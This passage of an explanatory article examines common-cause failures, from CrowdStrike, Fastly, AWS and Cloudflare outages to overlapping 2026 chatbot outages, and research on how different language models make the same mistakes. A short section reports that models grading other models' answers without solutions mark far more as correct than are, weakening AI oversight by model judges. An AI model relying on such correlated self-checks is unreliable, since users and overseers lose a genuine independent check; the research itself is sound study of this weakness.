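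CrowdStrike sells security software that watches computers for attacks. The software includes a sensor that runs on customers' machines and gets frequent updates from the company so that it can recognise new threats. On 19 July 2024, one of these updates crashed Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. When the sensor tried to use the 21st, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

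Two safeguards failed to catch the mismatch, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The validation program checked the update against 21 inputs and so found no error, and no test covered a rule that required a specific value in the 21st field. Earlier updates of the same kind had worked normally. CrowdStrike reported in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash.

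Vendors have good reasons to update security software this quickly. Microsoft had released a patch for the SQL Server bug about six months before Slammer, but many owners had not installed it. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences had to become automatic, because no administrator could react within minutes. Automatic updates solve that problem, but they can also deliver a faulty file to many machines before anyone notices the fault.

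Market shares of operating systems would have given little warning of the CrowdStrike outage. The faulty update went only to Windows computers running CrowdStrike's software. The outage came from a component that many computer users had probably never heard of, as outages at DNS, content delivery and cloud companies often do.

### From worms to answers

Unlike a worm, a wrong answer does not copy itself. Slammer could spread from one infected machine to tens of thousands without their owners doing anything. A false statement about airline compensation reaches only people who ask about airline compensation. People may repeat it on other websites, where a second engine can find it, but that takes human effort and usually longer than the ten minutes Slammer took to spread.

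All of an answer engine's users already depend on the same central service, though, so a bad change to the model or the index can affect everyone's answers at once. In this respect, an answer engine is more like CrowdStrike than a fast-spreading worm like Slammer. A correction can spread just as quickly, without anyone having to patch 75,000 databases or restart crashed computers, but it comes too late for a traveller who has already given up a valid claim.

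Artificial diversity is a much weaker defence for AI answers than for software. Memory randomisation works because an attack has to match the machine's memory layout exactly. ChatGPT's answers also vary between runs, but a false claim does the same harm in any wording.

The argument that a mixed network is only as strong as its weakest machine applies to a product that combines results from several indexes, as ChatGPT appears to. Each extra index may fill a gap in the others, but it also gives bad pages another way in. The argument doesn't apply when different people use different engines. If someone manipulates Perplexity's results, Copilot's users are no worse off.

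N-version programming also depends on comparing the programs' outputs, which most answer engine users don't do. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Someone who asks a single engine has nothing to compare its answer with. Comparison can also fail, as it would have on the airline question that all six tools in the Which? test got wrong.

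## What do outages at DNS, content delivery and cloud providers show?

Answer engines and the websites they read both run on rented infrastructure. A large site may pay one company to answer DNS lookups, another to deliver its pages and a third for servers, and each company has many other customers. When one of them fails, otherwise unrelated sites go down together. Providers often publish detailed reports afterwards, so these outages are unusually well-documented examples of common-cause failure.

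| Outage | Trigger | Main disruption | Some services that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyn, 21 October 2016 | A flood of traffic from hijacked devices | Two attacks over about six hours | Twitter, Reddit, CNN, Spotify |
| Fastly, 8 June 2021 | One customer's valid change of settings | 49 minutes | Amazon, BBC, CNN, New York Times |
| Amazon, 19–20 October 2025 | Two DNS updates applied in the wrong order | 14½ hours | Signal, Snapchat, Slack, ChatGPT |
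| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized configuration file | About three hours | ChatGPT, X, Spotify |

### How one fault reaches many sites

Dyn answered DNS lookups for large websites. Attackers flooded it with traffic from cameras and other internet-connected devices infected with the Mirai malware. The websites' servers kept working, but browsers could not find their addresses. IBTimes UK's *The massive DDoS attack that almost brought down US internet* quotes Dyn as saying the attack began at about 11:10 UTC. A second attack followed within hours, and Dyn had largely recovered from it by about 1 p.m. US Eastern time, according to NH Business Review's *Dyn issues analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks*.

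When a DNS lookup fails, the server that sent it tries again. Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016) reports that these retries worsened the attack on Dyn, a DNS provider, and made it look much bigger than it was. Dyn's first statement, which Channel Futures' *Dyn* reprinted, referred to tens of millions of internet addresses, but many of these belonged to ordinary machines retrying lookups. The company later estimated that there were at most 100,000 malicious devices.

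A hidden software bug, not an attacker, caused the 2021 outage at Fastly, a content delivery network. Fastly began installing an update with the bug on 12 May, but only an unusual combination of settings could trigger it. According to the company's own account, Rockwell's *Summary of June 8 outage*, a customer chose that combination 27 days later, and 85% of the network began returning errors. Fastly noticed within a minute but needed 40 minutes to find the setting. The network recovered quickly once engineers disabled that setting.

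Fortune (2021) listed the BBC, CNN and the New York Times among the sites that went down. These newsrooms compete with each other, and checking a story against all three normally gives a reader some protection against a mistake by any one of them. Their editorial independence did not keep them reachable, because all three used the same content delivery company.

### Backups that share the fault

Amazon's outage began in a system with a built-in backup. Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how AWS, its cloud business, maintained the DNS record for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the servers that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, applied these plans, so the work could continue if one copy failed.

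On the night of 19 October, one copy was running unusually slowly and was still applying an old plan when another copy finished applying a newer one. The slow copy had checked at the start that its plan was up to date, but this was no longer true, and it overwrote the newer plan. The faster copy then deleted obsolete plans, including the one that had just gone into use. That left DynamoDB's record with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it.

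Engineers restored the record in just over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted 14½ hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost its registrations for many of them. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but the queue was so long that renewals expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks took working equipment out of service because network settings had not yet reached new servers.

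The AWS fault was in one region, Northern Virginia, but some customers elsewhere also lost functions that depended on that region. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* also lists ChatGPT, Snapchat and Slack among the affected services.

Cloudflare's outage a month later came from a file that helps the company tell human visitors from bots. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes and sends it to all the machines in its network. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made one query return duplicate rows, and the file doubled in size. The software had room for 200 entries and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program that routes customers' traffic crashed. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare’s Global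 Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services that failed.

At first the change had reached only part of the database, so the system sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence, which led some engineers to suspect a coordinated attack.

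Extra copies of a system do little to protect against a faulty file or plan that every copy accepts, as with the 2024 CrowdStrike update. Buying from two companies can also fail to protect a business if both depend on the same infrastructure. In June 2025, Google Cloud distributed a policy update worldwide within seconds. The update contained blank fields, and many Google Cloud services returned errors for about three hours. Tauschek explains that several Cloudflare services also went down because a Cloudflare storage product relied on outside storage that failed in the same incident. A business that had chosen Google and Cloudflare as independent suppliers could have lost service from both.

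A failure at a shared supplier does not always bring down its customers, though. When an operator's typing error disabled much of Amazon's storage service in February 2017, many applications failed, but Netflix stayed up because its engineers had designed it to tolerate the loss of components. The number of customers sharing a provider therefore sets the maximum that can fail together, but how many do fail depends on how they use the provider.

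### Four AI services on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages within a few hours of each other, and users reported trouble with Gemini. The times below are in UTC and come from company statements and status pages, except for Gemini's.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
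| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None; Google listed no incident |

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence that day of a shared cloud or network failure, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a common cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*). A failure at one of the usual shared providers is therefore unlikely.

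Claude and Grok had a less obvious supplier in common. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage, and Anthropic is one of its customers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock market filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity in its Colossus data centres, the first of which is in Memphis. Anthropic also rents computing from other companies, which would explain why Claude had only a partial outage while Grok was unavailable on the web, in its apps and to outside developers. Claude's errors started seven minutes before Grok's, but status pages are too imprecise for that gap to matter much. The circumstantial evidence for a shared failure is good, although neither company has confirmed it.

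ChatGPT's trouble is harder to connect to Memphis. Some people suggested that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. By Sensor Tower's May figures, Claude and Grok together had at most about a third as many users as ChatGPT. Even if all of them had switched at once and used ChatGPT as heavily as its existing users, its load would have risen by about a third at most. ChatGPT's trouble also began 80 minutes after Claude's, and most people who want another chatbot open one within minutes. Software that automatically switches providers could have added more traffic than people did, and heavy traffic can expose a routing fault. The explanation is therefore still possible, though OpenAI's own account makes it less likely.

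The explanation that users switching from ChatGPT overloaded the service fits Gemini better. The reported problems with Gemini began within minutes of ChatGPT's routing error and ended at about the time of ChatGPT's first fix. ChatGPT also had many more users than Gemini, so even a minority of them switching could have noticeably strained Gemini. Some of the complaints about Gemini may have been mistaken, but outside monitoring also recorded failed requests.

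The remaining possibility is coincidence, and the companies' uptime records give a rough idea of how likely that is. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports 90-day uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If every incident lasted two hours, ChatGPT would have had about 3.9 incidents and Claude 6.5. Two such incidents overlap if they start less than two hours apart, in either order. In the 2,160 hours of a 90-day period, the expected number of overlaps between unrelated incidents is

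3.9 × 6.5 × 4 / 2,160 ≈ 0.05,

or about one every five years. If all incidents happened during the busiest eight hours of the day, there would be one every two years or so.

Three unrelated outages are much less likely. If Grok failed as often as Claude, all three would be down together about once in 600 years, or once in 65 years if outages happened only in those busy hours. These are rough estimates, because the companies count partial outages differently and the 90 days probably include 3 September. Even so, it is more likely that the Memphis outage affected both Claude and Grok, and that ChatGPT failed separately while they were down.

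Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes an earlier overlap in outages, on a morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down while Gemini mostly kept working. Two overlaps between ChatGPT and Claude in 27 months is somewhat more than the estimate of one every five years, but too few to show that the services are linked.

### November 2026

Another group of outages began on 12 November 2026, when Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide for about a day. Kerravala (2026), in *Six days, six outages*, traces the failure to a bug that Microsoft had introduced in July on its network gateway servers. Safeguards meant to confine a problem to one region did not work, and higher traffic and reduced server capacity made recovery harder. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, puts the number of people without email at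 450 million. Copilot also went down, although the fault was in Microsoft's network and not in the language model behind Copilot.

Over the next five days, five other large organisations had failures:

- Workday, which makes personnel software, had an outage that affected more than 10,000 companies. Its disaster recovery system had become connected to its live databases by mistake.
- The Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the US after routers became overloaded. Airlines cancelled 12,462 flights that day.
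- United Airlines delayed departures because pilots could not get final aircraft weights.
- JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of a day because of a software bug.
- Apple's iCloud, App Store and payment services failed after an internal update.

Nobody has found a common cause. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had looked closely at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks. He thought the outages happened because companies were patching much more software than before, now that AI models are finding so many vulnerabilities. Rushed patches could raise every company's risk of an outage without making the companies fail on the same day. The individual cases only partly support Clayton's explanation. Apple blamed an update, but Microsoft's main bug was four months old, and the aviation agency's trouble involved old equipment.

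The outages also looked more unusual than they were. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector, a website where people report service problems, received nearly six million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But it had recorded only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Far more people than usual noticed because the services that failed were very popular and failed close together.

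Smaller cloud failures during 2026 had equally varied causes. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, an underground cable fault that cut power to a Google data centre in London, and a Cloudflare clean-up program that read an empty value as an instruction to withdraw every network route in a set. Data centres that run different software can still fail together if they are in the same war zone.

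### Most AI outages affect one service

Memorable outages are a biased sample, because the failure of four chatbots on the same morning is more likely to make the news than the failure of one. Ookla, which owns Downdetector, counted outages more systematically. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports its results for four AI apps in the US. Ookla counted a "disruption day" whenever an app received more than ten times its median number of daily problem reports. It recorded six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

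| App | Disruption days, January–March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 39 |
| Gemini | 7 |
| Copilot | 3 |
| ChatGPT | 2 |

The other three apps had 12 disruption days between them. Even if Claude was also disrupted on all 12, there were at least 27 days when it was the only one of the four disrupted. If the 12 fell at random, about five would have coincided with Claude's. Most disruption days therefore affected only one app, and a Claude user could usually have switched to another.

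Claude's total is probably inflated. Claude had almost no problem reports until mid-July 2025, when its use took off. If Ookla calculated the median over the whole study, which ran from January 2025 to mid-April 2026, those quiet months would have made Claude's threshold very low, and a fairly ordinary bad day in 2026 could have counted as a disruption. For ChatGPT, two days are too few to show whether its failures usually coincide with others.

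Counting days also gives a large outage the same weight as a small one. Amazon's outage of 20 October 2025 produced more than 315,000 US problem reports, about as many as Claude received in the whole first quarter of 2026. The two quarters Ookla compared included neither that outage nor Cloudflare's in November. Single services fail much more often, but one failure at a shared provider can affect as many people as months of single-service failures.

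### Outages and false answers

An outage is obvious to users, and monitoring software usually detects it within minutes. Web servers attach a status code to every reply, and Cloudflare tracks how many replies carry codes for server errors. Its automated tests detected the November 2025 fault three minutes after customers began to see errors. When an answer engine gives a traveller the wrong compensation rule, the reply carries the same status code as a correct answer, so the error count doesn't rise.

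The outage reports contain small examples of silent failure. Some Cloudflare customers were still on an older version of its traffic software. When that version received the oversized file, it kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that used the score to block bots turned away real people. The software produced no server errors to show that the scores were wrong.

When the database failed, Amazon's customer support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding. During the outage, the system instead responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

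Answer engines can also hide a failure from their users. During the Fastly outage, readers who visited the BBC's site saw an error and knew to look elsewhere. An answer engine might have used stored copies of the BBC's pages, which would often have been a better outcome. But it might instead have written an answer from the sites that still worked, and its users would not have known what was missing.

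Engineers usually end outages by undoing a change. Fastly disabled one customer's settings, and Cloudflare restored an earlier version of a file. Restoring the last good version of an AI system's answer is harder if nobody knows when the answer became wrong.

Suppose a thousand people a day ask an answer engine about a compensation rule. A three-hour outage would delay about 125 of them, and most could ask again later. If the engine gave everyone the wrong rule for 30 days, it would mislead 30,000. The harm also depends on the subject, since an outage that cancels twelve thousand flights is far worse than a wrong answer about a film's running time. Still, an outage's length limits how many people it can affect, while a false answer can last until somebody notices it.

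| Lesson from outages | Does it apply to false answers? |
|---|---|
| Competing brands can depend on the same supplier | Yes. Two engines can use the same index or read the same pages |
| A fast global update can spread a mistake everywhere | Yes. A change to a model or index can alter many answers at once |
| Identical backups accept the same bad input | Yes. Asking the same engine twice may only repeat the error |
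| Failures at the same time may be a coincidence | Yes. Two engines can separately misread a confusing rule |
| Users switch when a service fails | Mostly no. They see nothing wrong |
| Automatic monitoring finds the fault within minutes | Mostly no. Somebody has to know the right answer |
| Undoing the change ends the harm | Only for people who haven't yet relied on the answer |
| Retries and switching users overload the services that still work | No. A wrong answer does not send people elsewhere |

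Outage records also cannot show which answer engines make the same mistakes. If the Memphis outage did affect both Claude and Grok, it was because they ran on computers in the same place, but different companies trained the two models. Copilot failed in November because of a problem with Microsoft's network, but it has used OpenAI's models, as ChatGPT does. The share of failures with a common cause, β, can therefore be high for two engines' outages and low for their wrong answers, or the reverse.

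## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A traveller who doubts ChatGPT's answer about a cancelled flight can also ask Gemini. If Gemini repeats ChatGPT's mistake, the traveller will believe it more firmly. The value of a second opinion therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistake.

Statisticians measure this with an effective number of opinions. For *n* models of similar accuracy whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

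n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The result is *n* if the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they are identical (ρ = 1).

| Models asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Three | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Nine | 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| No limit | no limit | 10 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The last row gives 1/ρ, the upper limit on the effective number of models, however many are used. The variance of the share of users misled, from the earlier formula, is p(1 − p) divided by the effective number. If nine equally popular engines have an effective number of two, the share of users they mislead would therefore vary as much as it would with two independent engines.

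Josef Chen (2026) adds in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that extra models improve a majority vote only if each is right more often than not. On questions that most models get wrong, every added model makes a wrong majority more likely.

### Nine models worth about two

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' output, and some use panels of judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as the right answer.

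The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the panel of nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent judges.

The average judge was wrong on about 32% of the sentence pairs. If errors had been unrelated, a second judge would have been wrong on 32% of the pairs that the first got wrong. A correlation of 0.39 raises that to 59%. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

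The judges all agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Two matching answers are therefore somewhat reassuring to a traveller, but much less so than they seem. Disagreement was a more useful signal, because the majority was right only 63% of the time when at least one judge dissented. A traveller who gets two different answers has good reason to check the regulator's page.

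Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o and Claude and 0.60 for Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 opinions, depending on the set of sentences. This comparison favors the people, because their most common label was treated as the right answer. A wrong label could therefore be more popular than the right one among the judges, but not among the people.

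The sentence pairs were also harder than most questions a traveller would ask, because Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed about. The right answer to those is partly a matter of opinion. But even on 179 easy pairs, where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent opinions.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared far more models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using the models' published answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers counted how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong.

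| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than expected by chance. The rate of agreement expected by chance is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

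Some of this similarity arises because one model is built on another. When two such Llama models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.9%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between these two models, but such close agreement suggests that they share a component, which counting brands would not reveal.

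More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company and, where they had the data, whether they shared a design and size. Their figures for Helm imply that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they pick the same wrong option 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, company and design mattered about as much as accuracy.

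Comparisons like this need care because accurate models agree a lot anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would give the same answer, given their accuracy. On four-option questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 81.3% of answers, mostly because both are right. Two that are each right half the time would agree on only 33.3%. If each pair actually agrees on 90% of answers, the accurate pair gets a CAPA score of 0.46 and the inaccurate pair 0.85. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of just its first choice.

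Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both exams. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind that chatbots use. They caution that the result covers only multiple-choice questions and that they do not know its cause.

Similarity also makes models poor at checking each other's answers. Goel and colleagues asked models to grade answers without giving them the solutions. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's answers as correct. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A traveller who asks another chatbot to check ChatGPT's answer faces the same problem.

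### Tests from 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) repeated the judging experiment with six frontier models from the GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini families. Together, the six models counted as only 1.88 independent opinions. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as between two Gemini models, but they were almost unrelated between a frontier model and an open-weight model, which anybody can download.

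*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates instead of multiple-choice answers. The average correlation between two models was 0.83, though a few very large quantities inflated it. Measures less sensitive to extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67.

| Pair of models | ρ | Worth, in opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's judges, on sentence pairs | 0.39 | 1.4 |
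| Two frontier models from different companies | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Two small models, estimating numbers | 0.64–0.67 | 1.2 |

The correlation in the third row is low partly because the open-weight judges were less accurate on that test, so it doesn't show that an open-weight model would give the best second opinion. A weaker model makes many mistakes of its own, which lower the correlation without making its advice any better. Accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference, though, because on a second test, where the frontier models were barely more accurate, the GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared far more of their errors than the open-weight models did.

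*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. A user comparing the models' replies would often have had no way to tell which answer was right.

Taking the most common answer from several models can be more accurate than relying on a typical model, but less accurate than relying on the best one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested groups of five models on ten sets of questions. The average member was right 65.5% of the time, the group's most common answer 78.1%, and the best member 84.7%. Groups chosen for the diversity of their models did slightly better than groups of similar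 ability chosen without regard to diversity, which scored 76.8%. Someone who doesn't know which model is best on a subject can therefore get much more accurate answers by asking several and taking the most common one.

Different models can also invent the same things. When they write code in the programming language Rust, they sometimes refer to modules that do not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of these invented modules came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models to make the same mistakes.

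*HalluScore* (2026) reports that weaker models often made things up on the same questions, while GPT-5 had a more distinctive pattern. This seems to contradict the finding about accurate models, but *HalluScore* counted raw overlap, and a model that makes few errors has fewer that can overlap with other models' errors. CAPA was designed to remove this effect.

### Similar models or hard questions?

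All these results depend on what counts as unrelated errors. Suppose half the questions in an exam are easy and each model gets 5% of them wrong, while the other half are hard and each model gets 55% wrong. Within each half, the models err independently. Each model is wrong on 30% of questions overall, so two models with unrelated errors would both be wrong on 9%. Any two of these models are both wrong on about 15%, which gives a correlation of 0.30. Nine such models would be equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones, even though the correlation comes entirely from differences in question difficulty.

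Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this objection on the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. They borrowed a model from educational testing called item response theory, in which the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. They fitted this formula to the data, subtracted its predictions from the actual results, and measured how strongly the remainders correlated for each pair of models. The correlations shrank sharply on both leaderboards, and some pairs that had looked strongly similar now looked slightly dissimilar.

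Measured similarity also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models did not look similar at all. The method labelled whatever these models got wrong as "hard", so it attributed all their shared errors to difficulty. The similarity between OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. A market in which all the models are alike could therefore pass a test for monoculture, because there would be no different models to compare them with.

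Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance, rather than from the data, which kinds of agreement they regard as normal.

On Hugging Face, some similarity remained after this scrutiny. The models fell into two groups that matched their developers and model families, rather than their overall accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues concluded that this leaderboard has a real element of monoculture. They could not reach a conclusion about Helm, where the models may be independent or may all be so similar that the method cannot detect it.

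Difficulty also had little effect in Kohli's experiment, accounting for only about 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent judges. But Kohli defined difficulty by how much people disagreed, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' results. A question that is easy for people but hard for every model therefore counts as a shared failure under Kohli's definition and as a hard question under Jo and colleagues' definition.

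The same ambiguity affects Kim and colleagues' figure of 60%. Their baseline of one in three assumes that models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, but exam writers usually include one wrong option that looks right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for models favouring certain positions in the list of options. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models still tended to give the same confident wrong answers, but the test had only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant.

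If every model makes the same tempting error about airline compensation, a traveller who checks with a second model will get the same wrong answer, whether the cause is similar training or a confusing rule. The cause matters more when deciding what to do. More varied models would help if the current ones share the error because they learned from the same text. But if the rule confuses almost any reader, new models from other companies could still get it wrong, much as Knight and Leveson's separate programming teams made some of the same mistakes.

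Models can also share errors without all failing together. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) used 50 models to make predictions on six tasks, with four wordings of the instructions, to test whether a person rejected by one model would be rejected by all the others. They found that the models were similar, but that rejection by all of them was rare. Even changing the wording of the instructions made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

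A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gave a more worrying result. Each of twenty simulated firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. But if every firm had ranked applicants perfectly, they would all have interviewed the same quarter and rejected the other 75%, so the simulation does not show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

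### From exam questions to web answers

Models in the exam studies mostly answered from what they had learned in training. Answer engines also read web pages, which could make their mistakes more or less correlated. A clear page from a regulator can correct a misconception that several models share. But if the engines all read the same wrong page, models that would otherwise have disagreed will make the same mistake.

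*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the largest test of answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 271 journalists who graded the 2,709 answers found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

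| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The totals differ mainly because Gemini's sources were often missing or unsuitable. Each of the four assistants had significant problems with factual accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, in 18% to 22% of answers.

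The assistants had similar error rates, but they may have failed on different questions. If four assistants each get a fifth of questions wrong, all four will be wrong together on about one question in 600 if their errors are unrelated, and on one in five if their errors are identical. The published results do not include how often the assistants failed together, but they do offer some indirect evidence.

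The broadcasters listed the six questions that caused the most problems and the six that caused the fewest, excluding sourcing problems. "Is Trump starting a trade war?" led to significant problems in 48% of answers, while a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup did so in 9%. If the models had strongly tended to fail on the same questions, some questions would have had rates near 100% and others near zero. The rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%. Estimating the correlation from the variance of these rates gives an average of roughly 0.03 to 0.07 between two answers to the same question.

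That is far below the exam results, but it does not directly measure how alike the assistants are. Most pairs of answers to a question were in different languages or came from different broadcasters, and only about 3% compare two assistants that the same broadcaster asked. Different journalists may also have graded similar answers differently, which would lower the correlation, and a "significant problem" could be missing context rather than a wrong fact. Two assistants asked in the same language could still share many errors, but the figures make it unlikely that all four assistants failed on the same set of questions worldwide.

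Different companies' products can make the same mistake. Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV had succeeded him by late May. When broadcasters asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT in Swedish and both Copilot and Gemini in Dutch named Francis. Copilot even gave the date of his death in the same answer. All three models had probably learned from text written while Francis was alive, and a web search ought to fix mistakes with this shared cause.

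A single assistant can also repeat an error across languages. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini denied in both Finnish and Portuguese that astronauts had been stuck in space, and suggested the user might be thinking of a film.

All four companies have since replaced or updated their models, and the test was unusual in asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems had already fallen from 51% to 37% between two rounds six months apart. But even as total errors fall, the share that assistants have in common could rise if the remaining errors are on questions that are hard for every assistant.

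To measure shared failure directly, researchers would have to ask several engines the same questions in the same language on the same day, and publish which engines got each one wrong. The Which? test described earlier did this on a small scale and found both shared and separate errors.

### Do people pick up the models' errors?

Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for evidence of people doing so on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, which made the three models equivalent to fewer than 1.2 independent forecasters.

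This figure overstates how similar the models are. Suppose two people separately give an event a 30% chance. If it happens, both are 70 points too low, and if it doesn't, both are 30 points too high. Their errors are correlated because they are forecasting the same uncertain event, even if they reasoned differently. The models did share a bias, though. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

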